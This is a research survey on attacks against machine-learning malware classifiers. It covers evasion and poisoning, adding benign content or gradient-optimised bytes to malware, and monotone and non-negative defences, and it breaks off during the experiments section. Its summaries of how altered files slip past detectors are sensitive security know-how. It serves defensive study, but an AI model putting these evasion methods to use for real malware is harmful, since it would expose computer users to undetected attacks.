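# Benign and malicious content in evasion and poisoning attacks on malware classifiers

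## Malware classifiers and what is meant by benign and malicious adversarial examples

Malware is software written to do harm, such as damaging a computer, spying on its owner, or locking up files until the owner pays. Antivirus programs try to stop it before or while it runs. For many years they relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns copied from malware that analysts had already examined. Signatures do little against malware that no analyst has examined yet, and *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 360,000 new samples a day. Many security companies have therefore added malware classifiers to their products. These programs use machine learning on many example files to derive their own rules for telling malware from harmless software.

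Attackers can mislead a malware classifier through evasion or poisoning. In an evasion attack, they disguise a file and submit it to the trained classifier. In a poisoning attack, they slip files into the classifier's training data. Either attack can use harmless or malicious files. It isn't obvious which kind of file does more damage, or whether a harmless file altered to look malicious can hurt a classifier as much as disguised malware does. Comparing them requires some understanding of how a classifier labels files.

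### From labelled files to a verdict

Malware classifiers are trained on files labelled malicious or benign, meaning harmless. Because nobody can inspect a million programs by hand, researchers usually take the labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. Anderson and Roth (2018) used it to build *EMBER*, a public dataset describing 1.1 million Windows programs. They labelled a file malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and benign if none did, and acknowledged that this made the dataset relatively easy to classify. For its successor, *EMBER2024*, which covers 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled a file malicious if at least five products without known business ties to each other flagged it. They had apparently benign files scanned again at least 30 days after the files first appeared, and discarded files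 that fell between the two categories. Labels in both datasets depend on the combined results of antivirus products, so a label can be wrong if enough products misjudge the file.

The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model until its output separates the benign and malicious training files as well as possible. It uses any difference that helps, even one unrelated to harmfulness. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) describes what happens when the benign files come from a clean installation of Windows: the models learn to recognise Microsoft's programs rather than harmless ones, and do badly on new data. Anderson and Roth found something similar in the Adobe Malware Classifier, an older free tool whose benign training files were largely Windows files. It flagged 53% of the benign files in their test as malicious, though they did not settle whether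 skewed data or the tool's age was to blame. A classifier measures resemblance to its training files, so an attacker may benefit from making a malicious file look more like the benign ones.

When a new file arrives, the classifier works through a short calculation, which Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, write down compactly. A feature extraction step φ turns the file z into a list of numbers, φ(z). The trained model f turns that list into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of malware. The operator has chosen a threshold θ beforehand, and the verdict is "malicious" if

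f(φ(z)) ≥ θ

and "benign" otherwise. Anderson and Roth's classifier, for example, had a threshold of 0.871 in one of its settings.

A false negative is a malicious file that the classifier passes as benign, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless file that it flags as malicious. Raising the threshold for flagging a file reduces false alarms but lets more malware through. A detection rate means little by itself, since a product that blocked every file would catch all malware. Researchers therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, for example the share of malware caught when 1% of harmless files are wrongly flagged.

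An example shows how much the fixed false positive rate matters. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), an evaluation of commercial detectors, estimates that a detector on one computer meets 50,000 files in its first year and that 1.16% of them are malware. That makes 580 malicious files and 49,420 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the user would get about 494 false alarms. Anderson and Roth's classifier detected 98.2% of malware at that rate, or about 570 of the 580 malicious files, so nearly half of all alarms would be false. At 0.1%, the false alarms would drop to about 49, but the detection rate would drop to about 93%, and the classifier would miss 41 malicious files instead of 10. Even 49 false alarms may be too many. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) puts the rate that the task often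 requires at 0.01% or lower, which would mean about five false alarms or fewer in that year.

An attack's evasion rate is the share of altered files that the classifier misjudges. This rate can overstate the attack's success, because the classifier misjudges some files before they are altered. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, found that one EMBER classifier recognised only 42.1% of the malware in one of their two source collections. More than half of those files would count as evasive without any alteration, unless researchers count only files that the classifier originally detected.

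Whatever the model, a higher threshold also makes it easier to hide malware and harder to get a harmless program flagged. At the threshold of 0.871, for example, a hypothetical malicious file that scores 0.95 has to lose only 0.08 to pass as benign, while a harmless one that scores 0.05 has to gain more than 0.82 to be flagged. Scores don't measure effort, so these gaps are only weak evidence of how hard a particular file would be to alter. Operators who want to limit false alarms for their users choose high thresholds.

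### What goes into the classifier

A classifier's feature representation is the form in which it receives a file. This representation determines which alterations to the file can change the score.

Raw bytes are the most direct input. MalConv, the neural network that Raff and colleagues introduced, takes a file as a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. It first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because byte 200 is no closer in meaning to byte 201 than to byte 3. Then 128 filters pass over the file in windows of 500 bytes, each responding to a pattern learned in training. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and the last layers combine those 128 values into the score. Raff and colleagues designed the network to ignore position because the parts of a Windows program can be in almost any order without changing what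 the program does.

MalConv loses the context of the bytes it reads. The same byte can belong to an instruction, a word or an icon, and nothing in the design marks which parts of the file will run. Demetrio and colleagues link this to the network's weakness under attack, because strong responses to inserted bytes can outweigh the responses to the program itself. Long files are also difficult. The original network handled about two million bytes, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) still lists extreme input length as a major challenge for byte models, which have since moved from networks like MalConv towards Transformers, the design behind today's language models.

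With the EMBER feature set, people decide in advance what to measure. The original version describes a Windows program by eight groups of properties:

- general facts such as file size and the number of imported functions
- entries in the file's header, such as the target machine and version numbers
- the names of the functions that the program borrows from Windows and other libraries
- the names of the functions that it offers to other programs
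- the name, size and randomness of each of the file's sections
- how often each byte value occurs
- how byte values and randomness occur together
- statistics on readable text, such as the number of web addresses

A program converts all this into a fixed-length list of numbers, with 2,351 in the first version, 2,381 in the second and 2,568 in the version of Joyce and colleagues. The EMBER classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees that take this list as input. On Anderson and Roth's test files, it caught about 93% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 92.2% for MalConv. Training took three hours, compared with ten days for MalConv. The 2025 model of Joyce and colleagues, tested on newer files, caught 94.48% at a 1% false positive rate.

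The EMBER list summarises a program's file structure well but captures almost none of its logic. It doesn't record the order of the instructions or what they do together. Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself only when it runs. This hides the readable text and much else that the list would otherwise record, although the packed part then appears as unusually random data.

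Code graphs are meant to capture a program's logic. In a control flow graph, each node is a block of instructions that run one after another, and each arrow is a possible jump from one block to another. In a function call graph, the nodes are functions, and the arrows show which function calls which. Adding text or pictures elsewhere in a file leaves these graphs unchanged, so attacking a graph model is very different from attacking a byte model. But building a graph requires recovering the code from the file, which packing also makes harder. Malware authors also rearrange their code to defeat graph-based detectors, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out. This changes the arrows but not what the program does.

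All these representations are static, meaning that they come from the file without running it. A behaviour record is dynamic. An analyst or the antivirus program lets the program run and logs the files it opens, the processes it starts and the settings it changes. Packing matters much less here, because a packed program has to unpack itself to do anything. However, the record misses any behaviour that doesn't occur during recording. Analysts usually run programs in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing malicious if it finds them.

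*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared sandbox records with about a million records from real users' computers in more than 100 countries. Classifiers trained and tested on sandbox records caught about 95% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. On records from real computers, the same kind of classifier caught about 17%, and training on such records raised this only to about 49%. Part of the drop occurs because an antivirus product typically starts with static checks, which take little computation, and watches only the programs that those checks could not settle, so the behavioural classifier gets the hard cases. This arrangement also means that an attacker who evades a check on one representation of a program may still have to evade a check on another.

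### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

A malware adversarial example is a malicious file altered so that a classifier labels it benign, while the file still works. A benign adversarial example is a harmless file altered so that the classifier labels it malicious. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) defines the benign kind formally by swapping the two labels in the definition of the malware kind. In an evasion attack, a malware example causes an immediate false negative and a benign example an immediate false positive. Attackers can also use either kind for poisoning, by adding the files to the training data, possibly with false labels, so that the classifier later misclassifies other files. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that makes the classifier misclassify files carrying a mark chosen by the attacker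 and treat all others normally.

None of this specifies how the attacker changed the file, which can happen in three ways. Benign-content addition inserts material taken from, or typical of, harmless software into a malicious file without changing the file's working parts. Malicious-content change rewrites, hides or removes whatever makes the file look malicious, while keeping what it does. Optimised filler consists of bytes computed for their effect on the classifier's score, rather than taken from harmless or malicious software. The first two definitions assume a malicious file, but an attacker can also add malicious content to a harmless file, or change the content that makes it look harmless.

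| What the alteration consists of | Malware adversarial example (malicious file, verdict "benign") | Benign adversarial example (harmless file, verdict "malicious") |
|---|---|---|
| Benign-content addition, or its mirror image | A password stealer also contains text and pictures copied from an office program | A calculator also contains inactive data copied from known malware |
| Malicious-content change, or its mirror image | A password stealer keeps its telltale code encrypted until it runs | A harmless installer has its code scrambled in a way that is common in malware |
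| Optimised filler | A password stealer contains meaningless bytes calculated to lower its score | A calculator contains meaningless bytes calculated to raise its score |

Adding benign content to malware produces a malware adversarial example, because "benign" describes the added material in "benign content" but the file that was altered in "benign adversarial example." A finding that benign content is effective therefore does not by itself show whether benign adversarial examples are effective.

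Real attacks do not always fit one category. GAMMA, an attack used by Kozák and Jureček and by Košťál and Jureček, inserts content from harmless programs into malware and searches for the insertions that work best. It counts as benign-content addition because the content is harmless, even though the search optimises the choice. MAB-Malware, an automatic tool, can insert benign content and can also swap instructions for equivalent ones, so its overall evasion rate does not show which kind of change was responsible.

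### Why an altered program must still work

Research on adversarial examples developed around images. Each pixel in an image is a number, and slightly changing any of them leaves a valid image that looks much the same. A byte is a number in the same range, but Park and Yener (2020) explain in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that changing one byte in a program's code can corrupt an instruction and crash the program. Malware that crashes does no harm, even if it gets past a classifier.

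Someone who alters a picture has to keep the changes small so that a person won't notice them, but few people look at a program's bytes. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore consider limits on the size of a change less relevant for programs. They instead require that the attacker can carry out the changes, that the program still behaves the same way, that the result looks plausible to an analyst, and that simple cleaning, such as deleting code that never runs, doesn't undo the disguise. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice researchers run both on a set of tests and compare the results. Demetrio and colleagues describe a resulting trade-off in which an attacker can either make deep changes and spend time checking that each version still runs, or change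 only parts of the file that don't affect how it works, which is quicker but often makes the attack weaker.

Many studies avoid all of this by leaving the program alone and altering only the list of numbers that the classifier receives. Finding a list that the classifier labels benign is then a mathematical problem. Turning that list back into a program is harder, and Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The EMBER list, for example, has 1,024 slots for the names of all imported functions, so many names share a slot, and the number in a slot does not determine which function a program should import. Adding any one function also changes other entries, such as the count of imports and the frequencies of the byte values, and some of those changes may raise the malware score again. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. Some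 lists correspond to no working program. A successful attack on a list of features therefore reveals a weakness in the model but leaves open whether a real file could exploit it. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, of which only about 40 concerned malware, and many of those never went beyond altering the list.

A benign adversarial example must stay harmless as well as usable. If material borrowed from malware actually ran, the classifier would be right to label the file malicious. The requirement is somewhat looser for poisoning. A classifier that uses static features learns from training files without running them, so a broken file can still harm the classifier.

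### Who pays for false alarms

Benign adversarial examples matter because false alarms cause harm, though this harm is less obvious than that of missed malware. The first to be harmed are users, who may be unable to run a program they need or may waste hours cleaning a computer that was never infected. *Spotlight on security*, an article by the antivirus testing organisation AV-Comparatives, describes a faulty update of April 2010 that flagged a Windows system file as malicious and made the affected computers restart endlessly. People who see many false alarms may also start to ignore warnings, including genuine ones.

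Software makers lose customers to false alarms, since few people will trust a program that their antivirus product has just blocked. They have some recourse, as Microsoft, for instance, reviews files that people submit as wrongly flagged. Users who are very sure of a program can also override the verdict, as text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) explains. But new and little-known programs are the most likely to trigger false alarms, and their makers are often the least able to withstand the lost business.

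A single customer's report of a false alarm can create a good deal of engineering and support work for the antivirus company. False alarms also hurt the company's reputation, and according to *Security* (2018) they attract much more bad press than missed malware does. They count against a product in public tests too. In the March 2026 round, according to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on the same set of clean files. The testers begin to mark a product down once it exceeds 10.

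AV-Comparatives reports that once one antivirus product wrongly flags a legitimate file, others often begin to flag it too, because vendors copy each other's detections. Researchers label training files by counting how many products flag them, so a false alarm that spreads to enough products could cause a harmless program to be labeled malicious in the next classifier's training data.

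## Theory: why adding benign content can work, and classifiers built to ignore it

Copying text from a harmless program into an unused part of a malicious program doesn't change the harm the malicious program does, but it can lower its malware score enough for it to pass. The reason is easiest to see in the simplest kind of classifier, which scores a file by adding up a fixed number of points for each trait it finds. Points are positive for traits that were more common in the malicious training files and negative for traits that were more common in the benign ones, so adding text with negative-point traits lowers the total.

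Suppose such a classifier flags every file that scores 4 or more. A malicious file has two suspicious traits, worth 3 and 2, so it scores 5 and the classifier flags it. The attacker then adds two traits typical of harmless software, each worth minus 1. The score drops to 3 and the file passes, although both suspicious traits are still there.

Now suppose that no trait can have a negative weight. The benign traits then get a weight of zero, and the score stays at 5 however many the attacker adds. To get below 4, the attacker has to remove or hide a suspicious trait, which is harder if the program needs whatever produces that trait. A classifier of this kind is monotone, meaning its malware score can never fall when someone adds something to a file.

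| File | Score if benign traits count minus 1 | Score if no trait counts below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file with traits worth 3 and 2 | 5, malicious | 5, malicious |
| The same file with two benign traits added | 3, benign | 5, malicious |
| The same file with only the trait worth 2 hidden | 3, benign | 3, benign |
| Harmless file with one trait worth 2 | 2, benign | 2, benign |
| The same harmless file with a trait worth 3 added | 5, malicious | 5, malicious |

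Cancellation works the same way in real classifiers, which use thousands of traits. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues tested an additive model based on about 67,000 short byte sequences. Adding the 41 sequences with the most negative weights got every malicious file past it. Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 that spammers could beat filters by adding words common in legitimate email. When Fleshman and colleagues repeated this on two public email collections, seven added words got all the spam past one filter, and four got it past the other. Their attacker knew the filters' weights, so these numbers are close to a worst case.

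Classifiers that don't add up scores can also be evaded by adding benign content. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, compares evasion to finding a rule of the form "A and B and not C means malware" and then supplying C. Any classifier that has learned such a rule, in whatever form, treats C as evidence against malware. The same can happen with behaviour logs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic* (2018) gives the example of a detector that treats starting a process from a standard directory as a good sign. Malware could start several such processes on top of its usual activity to look safer. The paper proposes making both the feature extraction and the classifier monotone, so that extra lines in the log cannot make a program look safer.

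### The same rule and false alarms

Forbidding negative points does not protect the harmless file in the table. It starts at 2, gains a trait worth 3, perhaps from inactive data copied out of known malware, and ends at 5 under both designs. A monotone classifier therefore stops added content from disguising malware, but not from causing false alarms. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental finding. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) makes a similar point, noting that if someone moved all the malicious features of a malware sample into a harmless app, a monotone detector would have to score the app at least as high as the malware.

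The restriction could make false alarms easier to cause. If the harmless file also has two benign traits, its score in the ordinary design starts at 0, and the added trait raises it only to 3, which still passes. In the monotone design, the benign traits don't lower the score, so it reaches 5. Whether this happens in practice depends on the threshold, because an operator who wants few false alarms would probably set a higher one for a classifier that ignores benign evidence.

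If an attacker can add anything to a file, a classifier that judges files only by which traits are present can't resist additions to both malicious and harmless files. Suppose it flags one malicious file and passes one harmless file. A third file with all the traits of both can be made by adding to either one, so the classifier would have to flag it to resist additions to the malicious file and pass it to resist additions to the harmless one. This is also an inference from the definitions, and it would fail if something limited what the attacker could add, or if the classifier could tell inactive material from the parts of a program that run.

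A designer who wants a guarantee has to choose which error to guard against. Fleshman and colleagues guard against missed malware, arguing that nobody who writes a harmless program wants a detector to flag it. That is true of authors, but other people might want a harmless program flagged, such as a competitor or someone trying to corrupt a classifier's training data.

### Non-negative networks

Fleshman and colleagues built the restriction into training. Their simplest classifier computes

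w · x + b

where x records which traits a file has, w holds the weight of each trait and b is a constant. It flags the file if the result is zero or more. With no negative weights, b has to be negative, or the classifier would flag everything. In the example above, b is minus 4. After every adjustment during training, the program resets any weight that has fallen below zero to zero. Benign files still influence training, because they help to determine b, but benign traits no longer affect the score of a new file. The same reasoning extends to a neural network if the numbers going into its final layer, and that layer's weights, can't be negative.

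The experiment used two million files for training and 80,000 for testing. Against MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, the attack added an unused section of optimised filler to each of 1,000 malicious files. It got 95.4% of them past the ordinary network and 0.6% past the non-negative one. Making the additive model of byte sequences non-negative reduced the evasion rate against it from 100% to zero.

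The restriction lowered MalConv's accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4% and the byte-sequence model's from 95.5% to 91.1%. Almost all of the new errors were missed malware. The share of malware missed rose from 2.8% to 11.2% for MalConv and from 1.3% to 11.5% for the byte-sequence model. Fleshman and colleagues think this is acceptable, since security products are already designed to miss some malware rather than raise false alarms. They also suggest running two models and switching to the restricted one when an attack seems to be under way, although someone would have to recognise the attack first.

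Kouzemtchenko tested the restriction on a public collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. The attack switched on features that an app declares about itself, and it got 96.7% of malware past the unrestricted network and none past the restricted one. Without an attack, both networks missed 6.29% of malware, but the restriction raised the false positive rate from 0.21% to 0.75%. The restriction can thus cause more false alarms instead of more missed malware, depending partly on the threshold. Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights during training instead of forbidding them. This did worse on every measure, and 18.86% of the malware still got through. One suspected reason is that a later layer can multiply a small negative weight into a large one.

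### Why MalConv does not become strictly monotone

In theory, nothing should have got past the non-negative MalConv, so Fleshman and colleagues looked into the 0.6% that did. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value. Malware in the training data was smaller on average than harmless software, so the network had learned to count padding as slight evidence of malice. Adding any bytes, even random ones, replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence, which was enough for some small files to evade detection. As a simple fix, Fleshman and colleagues suggest giving the padding value no effect on the score.

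Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022), in *MAL2GCN*, found a more basic problem. Non-negative weights guarantee that the score cannot fall when the numbers entering the network rise. But MalConv first swaps each byte of a file for eight learned numbers, and changing a byte can raise some of the eight and lower others. Keeping the learned numbers non-negative doesn't help, because a positive number can still be smaller than the one it replaces. The guarantee therefore covers changes that an attacker cannot make directly, and offers little protection against changes to the file itself.

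MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response, which offers some protection. If new bytes go in a separate place, the old responses remain, so the strongest one can't get weaker, apart from the padding effect. But inserting code into the middle of a program can change which bytes fall together in one of the filter's windows, or change the compiled program more widely.

Kargarnovin and colleagues tested this second case by adding benign-looking code to a malicious program's source code and compiling the result. The non-negative MalConv detected 0.08% of the 2,000 altered files, and the ordinary MalConv detected 7.15%. They suspect that compiling changed the bytes so much that the sequences the network had relied on were gone. Even if an attacker only adds to the source code, compiling it can replace existing bytes in the file. Entrants in a public evasion contest also evaded the non-negative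 MalConv.

Kargarnovin and colleagues' detector, Mal2GCN, starts from a function call graph. For each function, it counts how often 1,000 chosen library functions and pieces of text appear, so adding code to a function can only raise the counts. The network combines the counts of neighbouring functions, averages the results over the program and passes the average to a classifier. With non-negative weights throughout, it caught all 2,000 altered files, compared with 40.05% for the unrestricted version, and its accuracy on ordinary files fell only from 97.44% to 96.41%. With only the final classifier restricted, it caught 8.55%, fewer than with no restriction, so a single unrestricted step can undo the guarantee.

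The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because all 2,000 files came from the source code of one program, a tool for hiding other malware from scanners. The proof covers only material added inside functions that the program already has. It does not obviously extend to adding whole new functions, because a new function with little in it can lower the average across functions.

### The general guarantee and the features it needs

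Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, formalize what a monotone detector needs, starting from a list of changes that an attacker can make, which serves as the threat model. The notation z ⪯ z′ means that those changes can turn the file z into z′. As before, φ turns a file into a list of numbers, f turns the list into a score, and θ is the threshold. A detector is robust if no permitted change can get a flagged file past it, that is, if z ⪯ z′ and f(φ(z)) ≥ θ always imply f(φ(z′)) ≥ θ.

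Two conditions together are enough:

- if z ⪯ z′, then no number in φ(z′) is lower than the corresponding number in φ(z)
- if no number in a list falls, then f gives it at least as high a score

A permitted change can't lower any feature, and the score can't fall unless a feature does, so a score above the threshold stays above it. This guarantee holds for changes of any size, whereas the guarantees common in image recognition hold only for small changes.

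Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on transformed features. The transformed features can be very simple. For example, the only feature can be the detector's verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. If the detector is robust, no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0, so the feature never falls for a file that the detector flags. The published proof uses the order of the scores instead of the verdicts. This requires slightly more than the definition of robustness provides, since a robust detector's score may fall as long as it stays above the threshold. Either way, the converse means that designers who want this kind of guarantee are looking for a monotone classifier, but it doesn't help them find good features.

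The condition on features is the one that fails most often in practice. Suppose 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a value common in malware, a share of 10%. Adding 1,000 bytes with other values cuts the share to 5%, although all 100 are still there. A classifier that never lowers its score when features rise would lower it here, because the feature itself has fallen. The EMBER feature set contains many such proportions, which Gimenez and colleagues call fragile.

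To test this, they chose 40 features whose values would be hard for an attacker without the source code to lower, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of imported functions. They trained several models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless files, once with these features and once with EMBER's. They then used eight automated attacks to try to disguise 200 malicious files that the model had detected. The table below gives the results for four of the models. AUC measures detection quality as the chance that a model scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 50%.

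| Model | 40 chosen features: AUC | 40 chosen features: files that no attack disguised | EMBER features: AUC | EMBER features: files that no attack disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

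With EMBER's features, the monotone models were slightly easier to fool than the ordinary ones. Monotonicity doesn't protect a model when an attacker can lower its feature values. With the chosen features, the guarantee held, but nearly all of the protection seems to have come from the features, since the attacks rarely fooled the ordinary models either. Switching from ordinary to monotone trees raised the share of malware that the attacks failed to disguise from 99% to 100%, but lowered AUC by 16 points. A stronger attack might break the ordinary trees but could not break the monotone ones within the same threat model, so the guarantee has some value that this test can't measure, though that value may not justify the loss in AUC.

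Gimenez and colleagues then looked for ways to lose less accuracy. One was to keep only the EMBER features whose values never fell in 1,033 examples of altered malware. Monotone trees trained on these features resisted every attack, with an AUC of 86.7%. Another, ERDALT, has the network combine fragile features into sturdier ones. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent, the count for the first falls and the count for the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT tries to find such sums from examples of attacks and feeds them to a monotone network. On EMBER's features it reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted 96.0% of attempts. In principle it can handle replacements as well as additions, but only if the attacks it was trained on cover what attackers can do.

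### Paying less for ignoring benign evidence

All of these designs lose accuracy for much the same reason: a monotone classifier can't use the recognisable signs of legitimate software as evidence in a program's favour. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) trained and tested a monotone classifier on more than a million Windows programs. The classifier detected 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, a drop of about 13% from an ordinary classifier that could use any feature. Microsoft still put monotone models into its Defender ATP security product, and explains that they look only for malicious features. Even a valid digital certificate doesn't count in a program's favour, so attackers gain nothing by attaching one to malware.

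Herzog and colleagues claim to have reduced this drawback considerably. Their detector, MalSets, classifies Android apps by the set of strings that describe them, such as the permissions they request and the system functions they call. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole collection of items and the collection is positive if at least one item is. This suits malware because one malicious part makes the whole app malicious.

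The network gives each string in the app a list of 200 numbers, which Herzog and colleagues call channels, and then combines the lists. They show that ordinary neural networks for this task combine them by adding, which they call sum-pooling. Suppose one channel has the values from the example at the start of this section, 3 and 2 from suspicious strings. Their sum is 5, and adding two benign strings worth minus 1 each lowers it to 3. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value, which is 3 with or without the benign strings. Adding a string can never lower the maximum, so the strongest malicious evidence still counts.

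Sum-pooling has another weakness, even when no value is negative. Some channels respond mainly to benign strings. If an attacker adds many weakly benign strings, their small values can add up in those channels and outweigh the malicious evidence elsewhere. Max-pooling prevents this accumulation, because fifty strings with value 1 give the same result as one. But max-pooling alone isn't enough, because a single strongly benign string can still raise the channel, and the score falls if the last layer subtracts that channel. MalSets adds a last layer with non-negative weights, so raising a channel can't lower the score.

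The experiment covered 224,965 apps from Google's store, dated 2021 to 2024, about one in ten of them malicious. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the apps of 2021, updated it every month with labels for the 400 apps it classified with the least confidence, and tested it on the last 30 months. Five simulated attackers, ranging from one that chose at random to one with full knowledge of the detector, inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is low if either is low. The table compares four versions of the detector, all of which received every string in the app.

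| How the detector combines strings | Last layer | F1 without attack | Malware that the best-informed attacker disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-pooling | Unrestricted | 37.8% | 100% |
| Max-pooling | Unrestricted | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| Sum-pooling, no negative values | Non-negative | 36.3% | 0% |
| Max-pooling (MalSets) | Non-negative | 38.4% | 0% |

Requiring all values and weights to be non-negative provides almost all of the protection against the best-informed attacker. Max-pooling without this restriction stopped only 3.5% of that attacker's attempts, and sum-pooling with the restriction is as safe as max-pooling with it. Max-pooling mainly improves accuracy, adding about ten points of F1 without the restriction and two points with it.

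MalSets loses about a fifth of the F1 of its own unrestricted version, so the claim that it keeps the protection without the usual loss needs some qualification. This is still the smallest relative loss among the complete monotone detectors in the comparison. A monotone linear model lost 23%, monotone trees 37% and a fully restricted ordinary network 65%. The main advantage of MalSets is a better starting point. It beat ten of the twelve earlier detectors, some by a fraction of a point. The other two, both unrestricted, had higher F1 scores of 39.6% and 43.6% when there was no attacker, but failed completely against the best-informed attacker. Scores were low for every detector in the study. The results also come from Android apps in a single store, so they may not carry over to Windows programs, where the useful features are not all sets of strings.

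Part of the improvement comes from letting the detector use more strings. Earlier Android detectors usually fixed a list of 10,000 strings during training and ignored all others, although 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. MalSets uses a general text model to turn every string into numbers, including strings not seen in training. This matters more for a monotone detector than for an ordinary one. If every malicious-looking string that a monotone detector can read in a piece of malware also occurs in some harmless app, it can't flag the malware without also flagging the app. Herzog and colleagues report that a problem of this kind affects 32% of malware with the list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with no list. They explain the count only briefly, but it appears to measure this overlap.

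### Evidence that an attacker cannot remove

Every guarantee so far fails when the attacker removes or hides malicious traits. Herzog and colleagues leave removal out of their threat model and call it an open problem. Kargarnovin and colleagues list ways around their own detector, including packing and keeping text encrypted until the program needs it. In the example at the start, hiding the trait worth 2 was enough to pass under both designs. It would help a defender to know which traits the malware needs in order to work.

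Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for such traits in malicious PDF documents. They define a conserved feature as one that an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malicious function. For example, if a document attacks the reader's computer through a script that runs when the document is opened, the part of the document's structure that launches the script is likely to be conserved. Only 8 of the 6,087 structural features used by one detector were conserved, as were 7 of 961 features in a second detector and 4 of 135 in a third.

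When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick the 8 most useful features for telling malicious from harmless PDFs, only 3 of them were conserved. Many features that separate the two groups well, such as a missing author name, reflect attackers' carelessness and are easy for them to fix. A conserved feature may be just as common in harmless files, since some conserved features are needed for any document with a script to work. The most predictive features are therefore often not the most durable, and ordinary training does not account for the difference.

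The main test used EvadeML, an automatic attack that adds, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF and checks in a sandbox that the file still does harm, which makes it a harder test than additions alone. EvadeML evaded the detector with 6,087 features on 84 of 100 malicious files. It evaded a detector that used only the 8 conserved features on none of them, but that detector was too inaccurate for practical use. When set to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malware even without an attack.

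Tong and colleagues got better results by using conserved features to constrain the simulated attacker during training. They repeatedly retrained the full detector on simulated evasions, correctly labelled as malicious. The retrained detector resisted EvadeML for 62% of files when the simulated attacker could change any feature, and for 87% when the attacker had to leave the conserved features alone. The detector with 961 features resisted EvadeML for 2% of files before retraining, 70% after retraining without the constraint, and 100% after retraining with it. Accuracy on unaltered files stayed high, with an AUC of about 99.8% or more, though both detectors did slightly worse at very low false positive rates.

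Unlike a monotone classifier, this method comes with no proof, and whether a feature is conserved turned out to depend on how the detector reads the file. Tong and colleagues built another attack that wrote certain names inside the PDF in an equivalent encoding, which a PDF reader understands but the detector's feature extraction did not. The script still ran, but the supposedly conserved features disappeared from the detector's input. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files, while the one retrained on all its features, with the conserved ones held fixed, still caught 98%.

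## Experiments that add benign content to malware

If a classifier treats signs of harmless software as evidence that a file is safe, an attacker should be able to get malware past it by adding content to the file and leaving the malicious part unchanged. Researchers have tested this on classifiers that read raw bytes, measured properties or behaviour records. Some experiments added content from harmless programs, and others added optimised filler. Papers tend to call both "padding" or "injection", although success with one is little evidence that the other would work.

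### Raw bytes

The early experiments all attacked MalConv, and most of them used optimised filler. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues appended up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious files. Their attacker knew everything about the network, including its weights, and could therefore calculate its gradient, which is how the score would change if each input number changed slightly. The attack started with random bytes and repeatedly used the gradient to replace them with values expected to lower the malware score. It got 60% of the files past MalConv, while bytes left random achieved little. The added bytes came to about 3% of the length of an average file in the test.

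Kolosnjaji and colleagues don't report running the altered files. They rely on the fact that a program does not use bytes appended after its end. In one file they examined closely, the appended bytes were mostly a few values repeated many times, so they did not have to resemble harmless software to work.

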